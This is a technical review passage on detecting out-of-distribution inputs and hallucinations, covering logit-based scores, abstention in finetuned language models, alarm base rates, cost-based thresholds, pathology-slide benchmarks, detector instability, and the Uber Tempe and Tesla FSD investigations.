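Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, combine logits with groups of sampled answers. For a group C out of n samples, the uncertainty is

U(C) = −(1/n) Σ (average logit of the chosen tokens in x), summing over the answers x in C

A lower U indicates a more reliable answer. If five answers agree and their average logit is 20, U is −20. If only three of the five agree, with the same average logit, U is −12. More agreement and larger logits both lower U.

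The experiments used Chinese SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and TriviaQA, an English trivia set. The last two columns cover only the questions on which all the sampled answers agreed. Semantic entropy is always 0 on these questions, so its AUROC is 0.5.

| Model and questions | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, Semantic Energy | AUROC, Semantic Energy, all agree | Share wrong, all agree |
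|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.667 | 44% |
| Qwen3-8B, English | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.621 | 25% |
| ERNIE-21B, Chinese | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.589 | 23% |
| ERNIE-21B, English | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.658 | 14% |

Sampled answers that agree can still be wrong, and the logits help find some of these errors. But any informative score would beat one that is constant on these questions. Showing that magnitude matters would require comparing Semantic Energy with the average token probability on the same questions. Ma, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that logits behave like energies only because of how training starts and is regularised, not because cross-entropy requires it.

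Another detector performs well using the gaps between logits, which do not change when a constant is added to all of them. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) measured how far each hidden vector lies from the boundaries at which another token would have the highest logit, and divided this distance by the vector's length. ELogitNorm uses the same distance in training, without the division. On grade-school mathematics problems, the detector's AUROC for Llama 3.2 3B's wrong answers was 0.764, compared with 0.696 for perplexity, a standard score based on token probabilities. On a set of commonsense questions, the AUROCs were 0.692 and 0.632. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues warn that the advantage can shrink on TriviaQA, where answers are only a few tokens long.

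### What finetuning teaches a model to do with unfamiliar questions

Developers usually train a language model on a huge body of text and then finetune it on examples of good answers. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that a finetuned model falls back on a "blind guess" when it lacks the knowledge to answer. This resembles the reversion to the OCS in image networks, except that the guess minimises the loss only over the *unfamiliar* finetuning examples:

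P_unf = argmin_P Σ L(P, sᵢ), summing over the unfamiliar examples i

where sᵢ is the target response or reward for example i. To test this, they changed what Llama 2 7B saw for unfamiliar examples and kept the rest of the training the same. They measured unfamiliarity by how badly the model did on a question before finetuning. On TriviaQA, for instance, they counted the wrong answers among 12 samples.

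In one experiment with multiple-choice questions, the correct answers to familiar training examples were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but those to unfamiliar training examples were half B and half C. As new questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards 50% each for B and C. When the answers to the unfamiliar training examples were spread evenly too, the predictions moved towards 25% for each letter.

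One model was finetuned on TriviaQA with the answers to unfamiliar examples replaced by "I don't know". As new questions became less familiar, it gave that response more often, while a model finetuned on the true answers gave more wrong answers. A third model was finetuned with the same number of "I don't know" responses assigned to examples at random, and its behaviour did not depend on familiarity, so the first model's behaviour came from which questions had the response rather than how many did.

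Rewards had a similar effect. In reinforcement learning, the model gained 2 points for a correct answer and lost 3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options averaged −1.75 points. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when it also lost 3 points for abstaining, and increasingly abstained when abstaining scored 0.

These experiments complicate the use of logits to detect unfamiliar inputs, although they did not measure norms. A model that has learned to say "I don't know" may do so with high probability, so an unfamiliar question could produce a large logit for a good response.

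### Answering and abstaining

Language models often answer when they should abstain. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the testing firm Artificial Analysis's benchmark of factual questions. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not answer correctly. A model that answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, answers 30 wrongly and abstains on 30 has a rate of 50%.

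The rate therefore measures a choice between answering and abstaining. A model that never abstains has a rate of 100% unless it gets every question right, and a model that abstains whenever it would be wrong has a rate of 0%.

The AA-Omniscience rate does not measure logits, because a model could state a wrong answer as fact after giving the answer's tokens quite low probabilities. It does not measure knowledge either. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both described 38.8% of the subjects correctly, but Llama described 30.0% incorrectly and Gemma 58.7%, because Llama abstained far more often. By the AA-Omniscience definition, their rates would be 49% and 96%.

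Models' answers also depend on the form of the question. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about concepts that do not exist. The models treated the concept as real in 33.4% of cases when asked what it meant, but in only 16.2% when asked whether it existed.

When a model abstains poorly, its logits may still contain the information it needs to abstain well. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which models with the option to abstain withheld their low-confidence answers almost optimally, and the accuracy of the remaining answers rose to near the maximum.

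### Undisclosed data and hidden logits

The classes in CIFAR-10 are public, but developers of language models often keep their training data secret. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues point out that even with access, computing statistics over such data would take too much compute. The data are also so broad that the line between ID and OOD has become blurry, according to *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026). The line is clearer for a model with a single task. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a news summariser, for which a recipe is OOD.

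For general models, researchers use proxies for whether a fact was in the training data. Brzezinka used fame, Cheang and colleagues used Wikipedia page views, and Kang, Wallace and colleagues used the model's mistakes. None of these shows for certain whether the fact was there. A famous person's birthplace can be obscure, and a model can get a question wrong because a popular misconception appeared many times in its training data.

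Many deployed models also do not expose their logits or hidden states, so Cheang and colleagues studied only open models. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) works around this by training a smaller model to imitate the target model and using the imitator's logits. With Llama 2 70B as the target, this method detected unreliable answers with an average AUROC of 0.719, compared with 0.670 for entropy. According to the paper, the imitator may overestimate or underestimate the target's uncertainty.

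## Using the signal in a deployed system

A detection score affects safety only through what the system does with it. Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to sort tissue slides into two common cancers, and its software sends any slide with a softmax confidence below 0.9 to a pathologist. A slide of a rare third cancer shares enough features with one of the common cancers that the classifier gives it that label with a confidence of 0.98. No pathologist looks at the slide, and the wrong diagnosis goes into the treatment plan. A norm-based score would fail in the same way if the shared features also made the logits large.

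### The early safety argument

Amodei and colleagues (2016) described this problem in general terms in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. A system given data unlike its training data may perform badly and give no sign of it. In one of their hypothetical examples, a medical classifier is so confident in a wrong diagnosis that nobody flags the case for inspection. In another, an agent overloads a power grid because it wrongly concludes that a region needs more electricity. Some of the team had seen the problem in practice, when speech recognisers trained on clean recordings made confident mistakes on noisy ones.

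They also warned that a safety check can fail silently if it depends on a trained model, such as a vision system that reports whether a route is clear. They wanted a model under distribution shift to often perform well, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act conservatively or ask a person. Output norms can help only with detection.

*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) matches individual causes of shift to specific safety problems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that a shift alone does not mean the system has failed, because the effect depends on which features changed and how robust the system is. It also points out that a system's own actions can lead it into new situations, even if the rules of its environment stay the same.

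### Documented crashes

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test vehicle running Uber's automated driving software killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the collision from the vehicle's records.

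| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the test vehicle's way |
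| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the test vehicle's lane |

The software never labelled her as a pedestrian. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, although those positions showed her crossing the road. The repeated relabelling was a sign that the software could not identify the object, but the vehicle did not slow down in response.

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. During the delay, the system was supposed to verify the hazard or the operator was to take over, but the alert did not sound until 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show, and looked up about one second before impact.

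The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road, and it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking, and had cut the crew from two operators to one. The published timeline includes labels and predicted paths but no logits or norms, so we can't tell from it whether a norm-based detector would have raised an alarm.

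A dedicated warning system can also fail. In October 2024, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which has a detector for poor visibility. NHTSA lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it had reviewed, NHTSA (2026) found that the system missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. The investigation was still open at that point and was moving to its next stage, an engineering analysis.

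### How many alarms are correct

Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD. Its detector accepts 95% of ID inputs and 53% of OOD inputs, which is about the average FPR95 for the energy score across the 44 ImageNet models discussed earlier.

| | Accepted | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 9,900 ID inputs | 9,405 | 495 |
| 100 OOD inputs | 53 | 47 |

The detector raises 542 alarms, and 47 of them, about 9%, are correct. Even if a better score let the detector catch all 100 OOD inputs while still accepting 95% of ID inputs, only 17% of its alarms would be correct, because the 495 false alarms would remain.

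The share of correct alarms depends heavily on how common OOD inputs are:

| OOD inputs in 10,000 | OOD inputs caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 500 | 1% |
| 100 | 47 | 495 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 470 | 450 | 51% |
| 5,000 | 2,350 | 250 | 90% |

AUROC and FPR95 are the same in every row, so an operator can't tell from either measure how likely an alarm is to be correct. A benchmark with equal numbers of ID and OOD images corresponds to the last row, while a deployed system may be closer to the first.

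In the original example, an alarm can still be useful because it raises the probability that an input is OOD from 1% to about 9%. If the detector accepts the input, the probability falls only to 0.56%, so accepted inputs are not much safer than unchecked ones. Some false alarms may also flag familiar inputs that the classifier has mislabelled, which is useful if the purpose is to detect failures.

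### Setting the threshold by cost

The usual 95% threshold is a convention for comparing detectors. In a deployed system, the threshold should reflect the costs of the two kinds of mistake. Let a be the cost of a false alarm, m the cost of a missed OOD input, and q the probability that an input with a given score is OOD. Flagging the input has the lower expected cost if

q · m > (1 − q) · a, or equivalently q > a/(a + m)

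If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, it is worth flagging any input with a probability above 1/51, or about 2%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

The next table extends the example with invented error rates for two other thresholds. A false alarm has a loss of 1 unit, and a correct alarm has no loss.

| Share of ID inputs accepted | False alarms | Missed OOD inputs | Total cost if a miss costs 10 | Total cost if a miss costs 50 | Total cost if a miss costs 500 |
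|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no detector) | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| 99% | 99 | 75 | 849 | 3,849 | 37,599 |
| 95% | 495 | 53 | 1,025 | 3,145 | 26,995 |
| 80% | 1,980 | 25 | 2,230 | 3,230 | 14,480 |

The threshold that minimizes the overall penalty accepts 99% of in-distribution inputs when the penalty for a miss is 10, 95% when it is 50, and 80% when it is 500. When the penalty for a miss is 10, the conventional threshold is slightly worse than having no detector.

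This calculation requires an estimate of how common OOD inputs will be, which can't be obtained from familiar data. It also requires an estimate of the average harm from a miss, although one miss may be a harmless blurred photograph and another a rare tumour. Separate thresholds for different predicted classes can help if some wrong labels lead to more dangerous actions than others. The number of available reviewers also limits the choice of threshold. A team that can check only 100 of the 10,000 inputs can't use a threshold that produces 542 alarms.

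### Training a cautious default

Kang and colleagues built the rewards and penalties into training instead of adding a threshold afterwards. Their network predicts the reward for each available action, and the system takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Choosing the correct class earns 1 point, choosing a wrong class loses 4, and abstaining scores 0. Training minimises the squared error between predicted and actual rewards.

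The design relies on reversion to the optimal constant solution (OCS), which here is the average reward for each action. If a fraction r of the training examples belongs to a class, the average reward for always choosing that class is

r · 1 + (1 − r) · (−4) = 5r − 4

With ten equally common classes, r is 0.1 and the average is −3.5 for every class. The average for abstaining is 0, so a network that has reverted fully to the OCS will abstain.

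The network can switch to abstaining long before its predictions fully revert. Suppose it predicts a reward of 0.9 for "automobile" on a clear photograph. As noise increases, the prediction moves towards −3.5. It falls below 0 after covering about a fifth of that distance, and abstaining then has the highest predicted reward.

A standard classifier trained with cross-entropy does not default to abstaining, because "abstain" is not one of its training labels. Its confidence may fall on an unfamiliar image, but it still predicts a class.

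Kang and colleagues compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10, OfficeHome and the two BREEDS datasets, and included an "oracle", a classifier that abstains when its softmax confidence is too low. With these rewards, an answer with probability p of being right earns 5p − 4 points on average, so a well-calibrated classifier should answer only when p is above 0.8. The oracle's probabilities were calibrated on the shifted test data, an advantage the other two approaches did not have.

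The reward-predicting network, the standard classifier and the oracle earned similar rewards on familiar data. As the shift grew, the reward-predicting network and the oracle abstained more often, while the standard classifier almost never did. The reward-predicting network increasingly outperformed the standard classifier, and its reward was much closer to the oracle's than to the classifier's.

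A classifier that cannot abstain is a weak baseline when the penalty for a wrong answer is four times the reward for a right one. A classifier that abstains below a confidence threshold chosen on in-distribution data would be a stronger baseline. Kang and colleagues say that their method is probably no better than the best existing ones, and that they wanted to show how the OCS affects decisions.

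The default is also not always cautious. If 90% of the scans used to train a medical model are healthy, always answering "healthy" earns an average reward of 5 × 0.9 − 4 = 0.5, which is more than the reward for abstaining. Reversion would therefore lead the model to call unfamiliar scans healthy. Abstention would become the default only if the penalty for a wrong answer exceeded 9 points. A designer can calculate this before training, but changing the penalty later requires retraining the network, whereas changing a threshold does not.

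Reversion can fail, as it did for adversarial digits and for faces with impulse noise in the experiments described earlier. Kang and colleagues also left for future work tasks with several connected decisions, where abstaining at one step may affect which actions are safe at the next.

### Tests on pathology slides

*Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on a task much like the hospital example, using a benchmark of over 14,700 digitised tissue slides. In the main experiments, the familiar classes were the two most common subtypes of non-small-cell lung cancer, and the OOD slides came mostly from cancers of other organs. The study measured how well the detectors worked but did not measure harm to patients.

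A pretrained model first converts each slide into an embedding, a feature vector that summarises the slide. For the standard detectors, Kahya and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on these embeddings and computed scores from its outputs. Their own method, ZIO, needs no trained classifier. It builds a prototype vector w_c for each class c by averaging the embedding of one example slide with the embedding of a text description. It then scales the prototype and the new slide's embedding z to length 1 and computes

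S(x) = max_c (z · w_c)

This score depends only on the direction of the embedding, since scaling removes the norm. The table gives AUROC for four of the OOD sets.

| OOD slides | Softmax confidence | Maximum logit | Energy | Mahalanobis distance | ZIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.809 | 0.805 | 0.804 | 0.911 | 0.966 |
| Colon cancer | 0.779 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.949 | 0.988 |
| Breast cancer | 0.781 | 0.773 | 0.772 | 0.936 | 0.955 |
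| Brain cancer | 0.775 | 0.768 | 0.766 | 0.949 | 0.989 |

With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar slides, the energy score accepted 78% of the OOD pancreatic slides, while ZIO accepted 19%. The three logit-based scores also did slightly worse on brain cancer than on pancreatic cancer, although brain tumours look much less like lung cancer.

These results do not show that removing the norm caused the improvement. ZIO's score is itself a maximum logit, with cosine similarities as the logits. Its advantage may come from the text descriptions, or from avoiding a classifier that learns only what separates two lung cancers. A ResNet-18 is also an unusual choice for processing embeddings, since it was designed for images.

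The choice of pretrained model mattered too. Another version of the test used embeddings of small patches of each slide. On a second set of pancreatic slides, energy's AUROC fell from 0.804 with whole-slide embeddings to 0.444 with patch embeddings, which is worse than chance, while ZIO's fell from 0.972 to 0.888.

Slides of rare lung cancers were the hardest lung slides to detect. ZIO separated them from the two familiar cancers with an AUROC of 0.870, compared with about 0.97 for benign lung conditions. Mahalanobis distance, the next best method compared, reached 0.797 on the rare cancers. A hospital would particularly want to catch these slides, because the label of a common cancer looks plausible on a rare one.

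ZIO's results also depended on the choice of example slides. Kahya and colleagues repeated each test with 30 random choices. On the pancreatic slides in the table, the FPR95 averaged 18.9% with a standard deviation of 13.1 percentage points. A hospital that picked an unrepresentative example could have a much less effective detector.

### When the reference data change the verdict

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, measured how much a detector's score depends on the particular familiar images used to build it. Their detector uses the distance from an input's feature vector to the nearest class mean, plus a penalty for inputs close to the mean of all the data. They resampled the reference images 200 times and recomputed the score each time. The standard deviation of the results is the input's "verdict instability", T(x). Without the penalty,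 it is approximately

T(x) ≈ σ/√n

Here n is the number of reference images in the nearest class, and σ is the spread of that class along the line from its mean to the input. If the score varies roughly like a normal distribution, the probability that a new reference set would reverse the verdict is about

Φ(−|S(x) − τ| / T(x))

where τ is the threshold and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose an input's score is 0.2 from the threshold and σ is 2. With 400 reference images, T is 0.1 and the probability of a reversal is about 2%. With 25 images, T is 0.4 and the probability is about 31%.

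The full formula, including the penalty, matched the measured instability with an R² of 0.82 to 0.97 on datasets including CIFAR-10, ImageNet and skin lesion images. The lesion classes had between 80 and 4,693 reference images each, and when Lee and Kang replaced each class's count with the average, R² fell from 0.923 to 0.276. For the same spread, a decision in the smallest class is nearly eight times as unstable as one in the largest, so detectors may be least reliable for rare conditions.

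Lee and Kang also tested whether common detection scores could identify the unstable verdicts. For each score, they removed up to half of the inputs, starting with the least familiar by that score, and measured the average instability of the remaining verdicts. The table compares the results with those from removing inputs at random. A positive number means the remaining verdicts were less stable than with random removal.

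| Score | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | +2.3% | +1.9% | −6.8% |
| Energy | +2.0% | +3.0% | −14.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | +3.9% | +3.2% | +13.1% |
| A measure of local spread | −7.0% | −8.8% | −19.7% |

Removing images by Mahalanobis distance did worse than removing them at random on all three datasets. Very unfamiliar images tended to lie in directions along which the familiar classes vary little, so the detector's verdicts on them were stable, and removing them left the less stable ones behind. An unfamiliarity score is therefore a poor measure of the detector's own reliability. This is still no reason to accept very unfamiliar images, since a stable OOD verdict on them is what a user wants. Lee and Kang stress that stability doesn't guarantee correctness either, because a detector can make the same mistake with every reference set. They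 measured the instability of their own distance score and did not resample each of the scores in the table.

When the network is fixed, new reference data change only the threshold applied to the feature norm. If n familiar inputs are used to set a threshold meant to accept 95% of such inputs, the share it actually accepts has a standard deviation of about √(0.05 × 0.95/n), which is 2.2 percentage points for 100 inputs and 0.2 for 10,000. Separate thresholds for each class vary more because each is based on fewer inputs.

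### Safeguards around the score

Validation should cover the shifts that the system is likely to meet, such as new scanners, bad weather or related diseases. A detector that works on one shift may fail on the reverse shift. In the pathology tests, a version of ZIO that used only text descriptions detected slides with an unfamiliar stain with an AUROC above 0.999. When Kahya and colleagues swapped the roles of the two stains, its AUROC on brain slides was 0.147. On the same test, the version that used only example slides reached 0.9997, and the version that combined text and example slides reached 0.996.

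A second signal is most useful if it fails on different inputs from the first. Suppose two detectors each miss 50 of 100 OOD inputs and wrongly flag 5% of ID inputs, and the system raises an alarm if either one does. If their errors are independent, the pair misses 25 OOD inputs but wrongly flags 9.75% of ID inputs. If both miss the same 50, the second detector adds false alarms and catches nothing new. Energy and the maximum logit are computed from the same logits and had nearly identical results on the pathology slides, so they would make a poor pair. A detector based on another model, or a sensor that checks the camera, is more likely to fail on different inputs. A monitor for the whole stream can also reveal gradual changes that are not obvious from any single input.

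The system must be able to carry out the fallback safely in the time available. Asking a person to review the input may work for a tissue slide, but Amodei and colleagues note that it may be impossible in an emergency. The vehicle in Tempe was traveling at 45 mph, or 66 feet per second.

Human help can also be wrong. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo vehicle that passed a stopped school bus in Austin in January 2026. The trade publication School Bus Fleet reports in *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) that a remote-assistance error allowed it. An operator therefore needs to test the people and procedures that handle alarms as well as the detector.

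Logs should record the input, logits, feature norm, detection score, threshold, model version and resulting action. Investigators could then check whether a norm-based alarm was missing, late or ignored, which they cannot do from the published record of the Tempe crash. Someone must also review the logs. Uber recorded its operators' behavior, but the NTSB found that it rarely reviewed the recordings.

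Every model update requires a new validation, and vehicles may run different versions at the same time. In the Tesla case, NHTSA planned to examine how well an updated visibility detector works and which vehicles can receive it.

### Operating limits and official requirements

An operational design domain specifies the conditions in which an automated vehicle is meant to operate, such as particular roads, speeds and weather. Uber limited its tests in Tempe to mapped routes and speeds up to 45 mph, and ruled out heavy rain and snow. The software prevented operators from switching it on outside the mapped routes, but they had to judge the weather themselves.

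The Tempe crash happened within these limits, on a dry, mapped road, so a check on road type, speed and weather would have allowed the trip. The software had difficulty with a person crossing away from a crosswalk, which such limits do not describe.

According to the NTSB, US federal rules in November 2019 set no mandatory safety standards for automated driving systems. NHTSA's guidance covered 12 safety elements, including the operational design domain and fallback, but developers did not have to submit a safety self-assessment. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require these self-assessments and evaluate them.

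Arizona required companies to state in writing that vehicles tested with nobody inside could reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a complete stop, if the driving system failed. The state had no process for checking these statements, and the requirement did not apply to vehicles with an operator on board. Such a rule also depends on the system detecting its own failure. During the fatal trip in Tempe, Uber's software reported no sensor or system failures.
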